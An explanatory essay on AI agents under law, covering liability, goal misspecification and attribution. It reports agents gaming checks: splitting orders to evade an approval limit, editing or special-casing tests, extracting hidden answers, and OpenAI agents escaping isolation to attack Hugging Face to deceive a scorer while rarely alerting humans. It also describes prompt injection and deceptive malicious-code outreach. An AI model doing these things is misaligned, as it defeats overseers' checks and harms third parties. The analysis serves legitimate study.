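# AI agents and the limits of rule-based compliance: liability, explanation and misspecified goals

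## What AI agents are and what rule-based compliance means

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal over several steps, chooses its own means and acts through software tools. A customer-service system that reads a complaint, looks up the order, decides on a refund and pays it is an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts a reply is not. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies already use agents to screen job applications, process invoices, and write and test software.

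Because an AI agent chooses how to pursue its goal, it can cause harm that nobody ordered or specifically expected. A court or regulator then has to decide which person or company is responsible, and somebody has to explain a decision that developed over many steps. Often the goal itself is the problem, because the people who set it wrote down something other than what they wanted. Much of technology regulation and everyday corporate compliance relies on requirements that one person writes in advance and another later checks. Lawyers, engineers and regulators disagree about whether this method can work for agents.

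No statute settles what counts as an agent. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) surveyed eleven laws, guidelines and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted definition with binding force. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, does not use the term. It instead defines an "AI system", roughly as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. Nannini and colleagues regard the omission as deliberate and argue that an agent meets every element of that definition anyway. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* comes close to the definition given above, but reserves "agentic AI" for several agents that work together, while other writers also use it for single agents.

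### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that on its own can only produce text in response to text. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the parts that turn such a model into an agent. Instructions in ordinary language set out its role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier steps or sessions. Tools connect it to other systems, so it can write to a database, make a payment or control a device. Engineers call the software that passes messages between the model and its tools "scaffolding".

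Suppose a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken. The scaffolding gives the model the customer's message, the goal (resolve the request) and a list of the available tools. The model produces a plan and a first tool call, such as one to fetch the order. The scaffolding executes the call and appends the result to the model's input, which now shows that the order cost €40 and arrived yesterday. The model then produces the next call, perhaps a refund. If the payment system returns an error, the model can try a voucher instead, or open a ticket for a human colleague. Planning, acting and processing the result repeat until the model marks the task complete or a limit stops the process. The trace is the record of all these inputs, messages, tool calls and results.

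For Osmond and Jego, this loop separates systems with agency from those without it. On their account, the most advanced model has no agency if it only generates text, while a smaller, older one has a great deal if it runs in a loop and can write to a database. They therefore object to regulators who describe autonomy as a matter of degree. IMDA describes it in four levels. At the lowest level, a person reviews every action. At the second, a person approves the significant steps, and at the third, only the critical ones, such as a payment above a predefined amount. At the highest, nobody approves the actions, though somebody may audit them afterwards.

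The two accounts conflict less than Osmond and Jego suggest. The loop makes a system an agent, while permissions and approval points determine how far it can go before a person checks. Osmond and Jego themselves want regulators to govern both permissions and approval points, among other things. IMDA usefully distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, its freedom to decide among those actions. A company can narrow either one without changing the other.

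*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) defines functional agency by three conditions. The system must use information from its surroundings to generate actions towards an objective, represent in some way how actions relate to outcomes, and, when that relationship changes, adjust its behaviour to maintain its performance. A thermostat meets the first condition minimally and fails the other two. It turns the heating on below the set temperature and off above it, and can't do anything else. An agent with access to the same boiler could turn the heating down, call an engineer or write to the tenant, depending on its goal and what had worked so far.

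An agent with functional agency chooses how to pursue its ends but does not generate them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea by distinguishing goal autonomy, which only people have, from solution autonomy, which people grant to the agent. The distinction is a little less firm than the labels imply, because planning means breaking a goal into smaller ones, and nobody sets or approves most of those. For example, a person may choose the goal "resolve the request", and the agent can form the sub-goal "make the customer stop writing" as it plans.

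Businesses use agents for their solution autonomy, since a business that could specify each step would need only ordinary software. That autonomy also leads to unexpected behaviour. Employers face a similar problem with staff, and have long been held responsible for what staff do at work. But Reed and colleagues think agents are harder to predict than employees, partly because an agent may mistake a correlation for a cause, and partly because an agent bought from outside may have a risk tolerance that differs from its user's and is hard to detect. They also cite a July 2026 newspaper report that an OpenAI agent hacked another company's platform by itself.

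### Who builds an agent and who uses it

Several companies are usually involved in building and using one agent. The developer trains the underlying model. The integrator turns the model into a product by adding instructions, tools and scaffolding. The deployer uses the product in its own business. A third party is anyone the agent affects who neither supplied nor used it. These terms vary between sources. Reed and colleagues call the integrator the "deployer" and the company that uses the agent the "user", whereas in the EU AI Act "deployer" means the company that uses the agent.

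| Actor | Usual name in the EU AI Act | What it tends to know | What it tends to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | The model's limits and known failures, but not its eventual uses | Training and general safeguards |
| Integrator | Provider of the AI system | The sector, and how the tools fit together | Instructions, available tools, built-in approval points |
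| Deployer | Deployer | Its own business and the task at hand, but few of the model's weaknesses | The goal, permissions, daily supervision |
| Third party | Affected person | Often not even that an agent is involved | Nothing |

Real chains can be more complicated than the table shows. There may be several integrators, in sequence or side by side, and the January edition of IMDA's framework also lists companies that supply only the tools. The legal definitions, which *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reproduces, depend on what a company does. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its authority. One company can be both, so a deployer that takes a freely available model, wraps it in a loop and connects it to a live database has become an integrator as well. This weakens Osmond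 and Jego's objection that the separation between provider and deployer collapses in such a case. It is harder to answer their further objection that the definitions give no clear way to attribute what the combined system then does.

How knowledge of risks is divided among the parties matters more than what each party is called. A deployer may not learn of a risk because the developer keeps it confidential or is also unaware of it. Reed and colleagues point out that some risks arise only when one company's model is combined with another's tools. A deployer could in principle demand the missing information by contract, but it would have to know what to ask for, and its supplier would have to be willing to disclose it.

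### Liability, regulation and rules

The law can try to prevent harm or deal with it afterwards, as liability does. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief produced with the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes liability as legal responsibility for acts or omissions that harm others, which often means a duty to compensate them. In a negligence claim, the injured person generally has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove a lack of care, so the owner of a dog that bites someone may have to pay even after taking every reasonable precaution.

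Regulation sets rules in advance for how people carry out an activity, and an authority can often act on a breach even if it has not yet harmed anyone. Regulation and liability overlap, because regulators also punish companies after harm occurs, and judges consider official guidance and industry practice, among other things, when they decide what reasonable care required.

Legal duties also differ in how much they settle beforehand. A café is enough to show the differences.

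Suppose the law requires the café's fridge to stay at or below 5°C. This is a rule, meaning a norm whose content is set before the conduct it governs. The owner can check the thermometer to see whether she is complying.

*Interface* illustrates negligence with a shopkeeper who leaves her cellar hatch open while restocking, and a customer falls in. She can be liable even if no legal provision mentions hatches, because she owed her customers reasonable care. Reasonable care is a standard, which means that a court decides what it required when applying it to the facts of the case.

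A duty to serve safe food is an outcome duty, because it requires a result and leaves the method to the owner. If the food is unsafe, she has breached the duty, however carefully she cooked.

Finally, an inspector arrives with a list that covers the fridge temperature, the date on the fire extinguisher and staff hygiene certificates. Every item passes, so he records the café as compliant, even though the hatch, which is not on the list, is still open. This is an example of rule-based compliance, which means showing lawfulness by meeting requirements listed in advance.

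All of these have counterparts in the law that applies to AI. Reed and colleagues treat the principles of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, as outcome duties, since a company that decides why and how to process personal data must comply with them and be able to demonstrate that it does. This leaves little room for excuses. When the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud, the tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected the argument. In practice, though, outcome duties are less strict than they are on paper, because regulators publish guidance and tend to go easier on firms that follow it. Reed and colleagues estimate that the effective demand is something like due diligence, which is more than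 reasonable care but less than a guarantee.

The AI Act instead favours prescribed processes. Reed and colleagues complain that compliance with it tends to become a "tick-box activity", because a regulator can verify that a company ran tests, completed documents and reported incidents without judging whether it did any of this well. The Act also contains standards in the legal sense, such as the requirement that deployers assign human overseers with "appropriate" competence. The technical standards that European bodies are drafting under the Act are of a different kind. A company that conforms to them is presumed to have met the corresponding legal requirements, so they work much more like the inspector's list than like reasonable care.

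### The heating case

In this invented case, a company that manages rented flats buys an agent to handle repair requests. The company is the deployer, the software firm that sold it the agent is the integrator, and a third company, the developer, trained the agent's language model. The agent can order repairs from tradespeople, write to tenants and operate the building's heating controls. Its goal is to raise the share of repair requests closed within 24 hours.

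The agent works under three written rules: a human must approve any order above €200, the agent must not send tenant data outside the company, and it must log every action. This arrangement belongs to the third level of IMDA's scheme, where the agent operates and a person approves only the critical steps.

One repair will cost €570. A single order for that amount would need approval, so the agent places three orders of €190 each, and the work starts immediately.

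Later, during a frost, a complaint comes in about noise from the heating in an empty flat. The agent turns the heating off, which stops the noise, and closes the request well within 24 hours. A pipe in the unheated flat then freezes and bursts, and the water does €2,400 of damage to a neighbour's belongings.

Each action passes the written checks. All three orders are below €200. Turning off the heating costs nothing, so the spending limit does not apply to it. No tenant data has left the company, and the log is complete. Yet the property manager would hardly have agreed to either decision if the agent had asked.

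It is unclear who should pay the neighbour. The property manager never told the agent to turn off the heating, the integrator sold the same product to other landlords without trouble, and the developer has never heard of the building.

An agent's log records which command the agent sent and when. It may also include an explanation the model generated for the command, but that explanation may not identify what actually produced the decision.

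The goal was flawed because it rewarded quick closure, which is a fair sign of good maintenance as long as the only way to close a request is to fix something. The agent found another way to close requests, a pattern engineers call reward hacking.

A ban on splitting orders would have caught the €570 repair, and a minimum temperature for empty flats would have saved the pipe, but nobody had written either rule. IMDA recommends a more general rule, that humans approve irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. Heating can be turned back on, though, so whoever listed the irreversible actions might not have included switching it off.

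## How a badly stated goal produces actions nobody asked for

The company in the heating case wanted well-kept flats, but it gave the agent the goal of closing a high share of requests within 24 hours. Goal misspecification is this kind of gap between the goal people give an agent, or train it on, and what they want. Riedl and Desai argue in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that in a complex environment nobody can realistically list every acceptable behaviour or every constraint. Most goals therefore leave something out. This often does no harm, because the agent still does what its user meant.

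### Goal misspecification and other failures

An agent can also cause harm when its goal is sound, most simply by making a mistake. Riedl and Desai mention an airline's chatbot that authorised a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. Correct information about the policy would have prevented the error, since nobody had given the chatbot a goal that favoured cheap fares.

Goal misgeneralisation is harder to spot. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, use the term for an agent that pursues a proxy goal, which matched the real objective during training but departs from it in use. Suppose a developer rewarded a maintenance agent only when a tenant confirmed that a fault was gone. The reward is correct, but the agent may have learned to stop complaints, because in training complaints stopped only when somebody fixed the fault. An agent with that goal would have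 no reason to repair the heating in an empty flat, where nobody complains of the cold.

Outsiders can also plant instructions by hiding a command in a web page or an email, which the agent then treats as if it came from its user. This is called prompt injection. Syed and colleagues trace it to a basic weakness of language models, which do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text. In one benchmark they review, such attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent built on GPT-4, a model from 2023.

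Finally, the user may intend harm. A fraudster whose agent defrauds people has stated the goal clearly. Riedl and Desai call this the "bad tool" problem and contrast it with the "errant tool", which exceeds its user's wishes.

Some cases are hard to classify. Syed and colleagues class an agent that sends spam to maximise "email responses" as a case of goal misgeneralisation. But if a company told the agent to maximise email responses, the company misspecified the goal and the agent did not mislearn it. Deciding between the two requires knowing what the developer rewarded in training, which a deployer seldom knows. Syed and colleagues also class an agent's deletion of active files that match the word "old" as a misread instruction. The instruction could equally have been badly worded, although an employee given the same one would probably check whether anyone still used the files.

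Riedl and Desai describe a shopping agent that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs. The agent made a mistake if it overlooked the fees, but if it saw the total and went ahead because its instructions set no price limit, the instructions were incomplete.

In the heating case, the agent may have made a mistake by failing to work out that an unheated pipe would freeze. But even if it had foreseen the burst pipe, its goal would have given it no reason to leave the heating on, because a quick closure counted towards the goal and the neighbour's belongings did not. The company had misspecified the goal either way, and the agent's shortcut was reward hacking.

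The three €190 orders are different because they were for a real repair. The agent did the task the company intended, so this was not reward hacking in the strict sense. The flaw was in the spending limit, which applied to each order, although the company wanted to see expensive repairs before they went ahead. It makes sense to call this goal misspecification too, because the limits are part of the goal the company gives the agent.

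### How a proxy displaces the real aim

Goal misspecification can cause harm without malice or malfunction. Somebody wants a result that is hard to measure, such as good maintenance, and chooses a measure that usually accompanies it, such as quick closure of repair requests. The agent searches for actions that improve the measure. Some produce the intended result and others are shortcuts, and the agent has no reason to avoid the shortcuts unless the measure reflects the difference. It will take a shortcut even if doing so uses up something the measure leaves out.

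A deployer can introduce a proxy when it sets the goal, but a developer may already have introduced another in training. Developers often use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. In a well-known example, which appears in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course.

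An invented model shows how far a score can diverge from the real aim. Suppose the maintenance agent divides ten hours of work a day between speed (closing requests) and soundness (finding and fixing causes). If it spends *s* hours on speed, 10 − *s* remain for soundness. The company's benefit is *s* × (10 − *s*), because it gains nothing from a request closed without a repair or from a repair that is never delivered. The agent's score is *s*.

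| Hours on speed | Hours on soundness | Agent's score | Company's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Up to five hours, the score and the benefit rise together, and a manager who saw only this range would conclude that the score worked well. Beyond five hours, each extra point reduces the benefit to the company, and the highest score brings no benefit. The agent neglects soundness because time spent on it earns no points.

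The loss is total because, in the model, each quality is worthless without the other. If the benefit were the sum of the square roots of the two amounts, speed could partly make up for a lack of soundness, and the agent's choice would lose the company about 29 per cent of the best attainable benefit. If an hour spent on speed were always worth as much as an hour spent on soundness, the company would lose nothing.

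Suppose the company requires at least three hours on soundness. The agent then spends seven hours on speed and three on soundness, and the benefit is 21, not far below the maximum of 25. A rule can therefore help a lot if somebody knows what the score omits.

But the agent may then discover that it can also close requests by switching things off. Suppose the building's condition starts at ten units, the agent gains one point of speed for each unit it gives up, and the company's benefit is multiplied by the fraction of the building's condition that remains. The agent still spends three hours on soundness, as the rule requires, but it gives up all ten units and reaches a score of 17, while the benefit falls to zero. Nobody had protected the building's condition, because no human repairer would have thought of trading it for speed. A less capable agent might never have discovered this option,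 and would then have served the company better.

### The comparison with incomplete contracts

Employers have a similar problem. No contract covers every situation, and a firm that pays for what it can measure may get less effort on everything else. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, compares a misspecified goal to an incomplete contract. If the comparison holds, stating goals more carefully will help only up to a point, since even well-advised companies with a lot at stake leave gaps in their contracts. Understanding how people manage to work under such contracts then becomes important.

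People can follow incomplete instructions largely because of terms that nobody wrote down. Riedl and Desai explain that some of these terms come from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Suppose you ask someone to send a document overnight, for at most $100, so that it arrives by 10 a.m. One service costs $95 and another $75, but the cheaper one has had problems recently. Your agent can reasonably choose the more expensive one, because agents have authority to do what they reasonably understand the task to need. An agent who spends $150 without authority would have to pay the extra $50. Agents also owe you a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act for your benefit in matters you never mentioned.

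AI agents differ from human repairers in ways that limit the comparison. A human repairer knows that a frozen pipe matters even if the work order doesn't mention pipes, and may have to face the neighbour, the employer and perhaps a court. Riedl and Desai point out that software faces no such penalties, but they are more optimistic about its knowledge of what people want. Developers train language models to follow instructions and avoid harm, which also makes the models better at inferring what a request left unsaid. In their view, an agent with a harmless goal is therefore increasingly unlikely to choose a plan that overtly harms anyone.

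That expectation was reasonable in 2025, but it assumes that an agent that understands the unwritten terms will also respect them. Later experiments and incidents give reason to doubt this.

### Agents that choose the score over the instruction

Researchers can separate understanding from obedience by telling an agent plainly what matters and then scoring it on something else. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) did this with programming tasks from two established collections. LiveCodeBench consists of self-contained problems, while SWE-bench uses faults in real software projects with many files. Programmers normally check code with tests that run it and compare the result with an expected one. The researchers altered these tests to contradict the written task. One version changed a single expected result, so that a function whose correct answer was 2 had to return 3.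 Another added a test that contradicted an existing one.

The researchers told the agents to follow the written task where it conflicted with the tests, and not to modify the tests. Correct code would always fail the tests, so an agent could pass only by disobeying the instructions.

GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered result and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9 per cent of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered result. Some agents edited the tests despite the prohibition. Others obeyed it literally but wrote code that recognised a particular test, or that counted how often the test had called it and changed its answer accordingly. More capable models generally cheated more, which is consistent with the proxy model, but two newer models from Anthropic cheated less than an older one.

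The wording of the instruction made a large difference. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under a loose instruction. Under a strict instruction that told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, it cheated 1 per cent of the time. Another OpenAI model, o3, still cheated 33 per cent of the time under the strict instruction. On SWE-bench, the strict instruction lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66 to 54 per cent.

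On those harder tasks, Zhong and colleagues had more success when they let the agents flag a task for a human and stop. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, though Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but it also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. The researchers made every task impossible on purpose, so these percentages do not estimate how often agents cheat on work they can do honestly.

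Newer models also cheat. In June 2026, METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffolding (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

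METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The estimate depended mainly on how METR treated the attempts in which the model had cheated.

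| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It had the same problem as the property company, since a passed test does not always indicate ability. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post before publication, which is a reason to be cautious about anything reassuring in it but gives little reason to doubt the finding that the model cheated.

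The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has reported similar results. Every frontier model it tested for cheating cheated, according to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*.

In late July 2026, AISI found agents acting against people outside the exercise as well. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents had open internet access and some of their safety filters were off. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports 122 runs with seven models, and 19 actions outside the intended scope in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious sequence, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a real person to accept it. The person rejected it, and AISI found no evidence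 that anyone was harmed.

It is less clear whether the agents disobeyed an instruction or exploited a gap in one. AISI's technical report lists five factors that may have contributed. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, one is that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. Yet OpenAI said that the test prompt prohibited the internet access involved in its model's two actions, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. The difference hardly matters for the invented identities, since a human tester would not need a written rule against deceiving strangers into running malicious code. AISI urged caution about the results and, as Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports, acknowledged that its test design had partly enabled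 the behaviour. It identified no such action in the other 112 runs.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had a much larger incident in the same month. It was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which an agent attacks a piece of software and retrieves a "flag", data that proves the attack worked. Each agent was instructed to use only one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

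METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks had no solution. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models before the incident. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those the agents later discussed among themselves.

Agents that could not solve their tasks found ways to reach the internet and one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they gained access to servers, credentials and some private data. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. In *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, The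 Record expected the incident to raise questions about liability.

In July, Fortune (2026) gave the obvious explanation, that the agents were looking for the test answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and wrote that they may not even have considered this cheating. A month later, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, who had analysed the agents' messages and written reasoning, published a stranger explanation.

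Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents found a way to work out the correct flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they obtained the flag. They therefore tried to find out how the scorer worked, hoping to deceive it, and attacked Hugging Face partly for this purpose.

METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and METR classed 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other attempts. Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. These numbers are rough because METR used AI agents to classify the motives and did not have time to check the results carefully. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for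 solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident.

The agents wrongly believed that OpenAI's version of the scorer checked how they had obtained their flags. They spent days trying to satisfy this nonexistent requirement, and the attack did nothing to improve their scores. To predict an agent's behaviour from its goal, one may therefore also need to know how the agent believes others will judge the result.

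METR also found that the agents often knew they were exceeding their task. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, it found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part, and others limited what they did. Across some 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. So the agents could often tell what the people they were acting for would have wanted, but this seldom changed what they did.

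The proxy model does not explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks for the benefit of others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not have done. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board. This resembles prompt injection, except that the message came from another of OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI believes the agents began communicating without authorisation because they generalised from training in which it had allowed them to work together. If so, this part of the incident was closer to goal misgeneralisation than to a badly stated goal.

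The reward OpenAI used in training probably contributed too. The company found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced it. OpenAI used that model only for internal research and ran it with fewer safeguards than its products have. In a later test, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's instructions and scaffolding could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

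### Can developers train the problem away?

A fall of that size supports the view that these failures are an engineering problem, which developers can solve with better training and better environments for the model. So do the results Zhong and colleagues obtained by giving agents a way out. OpenAI says it is expanding training that rewards agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also training them to distrust unauthorised instructions.

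AI systems may be able to do part of this work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI systems look for ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The systems proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the researchers had held back, to audits over several turns of conversation, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the systems human researchers' ideas to start from did not improve the results.

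The held-back benchmark matters because a method that only taught a model to pass the tests used in its development would be another case of reward hacking. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measured, and limit their conclusion to failures that researchers have characterised well. A deployed agent has its own tools and permissions, pursues a goal its deployer wrote, and faces situations that no benchmark covers. A landlord therefore cannot infer from a lower deception score whether the agent will turn off the heating during a frost.

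It may also be hard to tell whether training has worked. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because OpenAI had been able to detect and report the behaviour. If a future model showed far fewer such failures, METR says it might become more concerned, because the model could have learned to evade detection. A drop in detected failures could still reflect real improvement, but a developer needs other evidence to show that it does. METR thinks outsiders could check this only with deep access to the developer's internal systems.

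Even if training succeeded and the agent sincerely tried to do what the property company wanted, it would need to know how much noise the company would tolerate to keep an empty flat warm, and the company may never have decided. The agent could ask, but the request might then stay open for more than 24 hours.

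## Whose act it is when an agent exceeds its instructions

The property company's agent turned off the heating without asking. The neighbour lost €2,400 and cannot sue software, so a claim depends on treating what the agent did as the act of a person or company, which lawyers call attribution.

Attributing an act to someone does not settle whether they were at fault. If a driver hits a cyclist, the act is clearly the driver's, but a court may still find that she drove with proper care. Attribution also does not require the agent to be a legal person, meaning someone or something, such as a company, that can hold rights and duties, sue and be sued. Software is not a legal person. According to Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*, only a legal person can be liable in most countries.

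The airline chatbot that Riedl and Desai mention led to a case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, that involved attribution, fault and personhood. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

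Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument in 2024. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the tribunal reasoned that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. After attributing the chatbot's statement to Air Canada, the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer, Moffatt, C$650.88 in damages. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information, whereas an agent could have paid the refund itself.

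### The agent as a tool

The simplest view is that an agent is a tool, so its actions are its user's actions. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, compares a program that enters into transactions to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If the program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty instrument.

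DeMott was the chief drafter of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of US case law that judges often follow. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the agent, agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control, and the principal agrees to this. Both must be persons, and a program can't hold rights or obligations, so the Restatement treats it as an instrument of the person who uses it. Powell, who has written on legal personhood for autonomous systems, expects such systems to test this position.

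The tool model stops a company from keeping the transactions it likes and disowning the rest. It also gives outsiders an identifiable party. But unlike a typewriter, an AI agent chooses how to carry out its task, and the integrator may have shaped that choice without telling the user. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450, and buys it at the higher price because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. The user pays, even though the agent was partly working for somebody else.

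That is a good reason to let the user recover money from the company behind the agent, but a weaker reason to release the user from liability to outsiders, who usually can't see whose instructions the agent followed.

On this model, the property company itself placed the three €190 orders and turned off the heating. In a negligence claim, the neighbour would still have to prove that the company had been careless, for example in giving the agent access to the heating controls. The neighbour could not rely on carelessness by the agent, because a tool can't be careless.

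### The agent as an employee

The neighbour would have an easier claim against the company if a human caretaker had done this. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them well. A court would probably find a caretaker careless if he turned off the heating during a frost to stop a noise, and the company would then have to pay.

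The argument for treating AI agents similarly is that employees also choose how to do their work and sometimes exceed their instructions, and courts have long dealt with both. A court could compare the agent's conduct with that of a reasonable caretaker. The neighbour would recover the €2,400 without having to investigate how the company chose or configured the software.

Vicarious liability, however, requires an employee who can commit a wrong and who agreed to the employment. Courts would have to treat software as a person for this purpose only. They would also have to decide what to do with the doctrine's limits, such as the rule that an employer can escape liability if the employee was on what judges call a "frolic", pursuing business of his own. DeMott rejects any comparison between a frolic and a malfunctioning program.

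The frolic exception would probably not help the property company, since its agent was closing a repair request, which was its job. It could matter more in a case like the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task. If courts accepted the exception for software, a company could cite its agent's worst departures from instructions as a defence.

### The agent as a legal person

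Legislators could instead make the agent a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots. The robots would have had to compensate for any damage they caused. The Commission never proposed such a status. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, cite a more recent argument by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, who expect artificial general intelligence soon and want the law to treat it as it treats humans. Powell also considers an indirect route through "algorithmic entities", which are companies that software controls.

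Companies are legal persons, so a legal person doesn't have to be human. A registered AI agent with its own money or insurance would give injured people one obvious defendant, so they wouldn't have to work out what each company in the supply chain had done.

The neighbour could sue the agent for €2,400, but would collect it only if somebody had funded or insured the agent for at least that much. Legislators who required the property company or the integrator to provide the money would already have decided who should pay, and could make that company liable directly. Without such a requirement, the companies could assign a risky activity to an agent with no assets and leave the neighbour with a worthless claim.

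A separate fund doesn't require personhood. In Roman law, an enslaved person could trade with a fund called the *peculium*, and the owner's liability for that trade was generally limited to the value of the fund unless the owner had authorised more. The law could cap a deployer's liability in the same way without giving software any rights, although victims would bear any losses above the cap.

### Authority and what limits it

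The plumber has done the €570 repair and wants to be paid, but the property company says it never approved the expense. When a human agent makes such a deal, courts look at the agent's authority to decide whether the deal binds the principal.

An agent has actual authority for an action if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants it done. The communication can be express, such as a written instruction, or implied by the nature of the task and past dealings. A caretaker who can spend up to €200 without approval would have authority for an ordinary €190 repair. He could hardly believe that the company wanted him to split a €570 repair into three €190 orders to avoid its approval, so he would lack actual authority for those orders. If the manager had watched him do this for months without objecting, he might have gained that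 authority.

The plumber may still have a claim through apparent authority. The plumber must have reasonably believed that the agent had authority, and that belief must come from something the principal did. DeMott describes two cases that show how much this matters.

In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.*, a record company sent an agent to hire singers for recitals. The company had told him to promise payment only from each recital's revenue, but he promised unconditional fees, as was normal in the music business. The singers did not know about the restriction, and the company had to honour the contracts.

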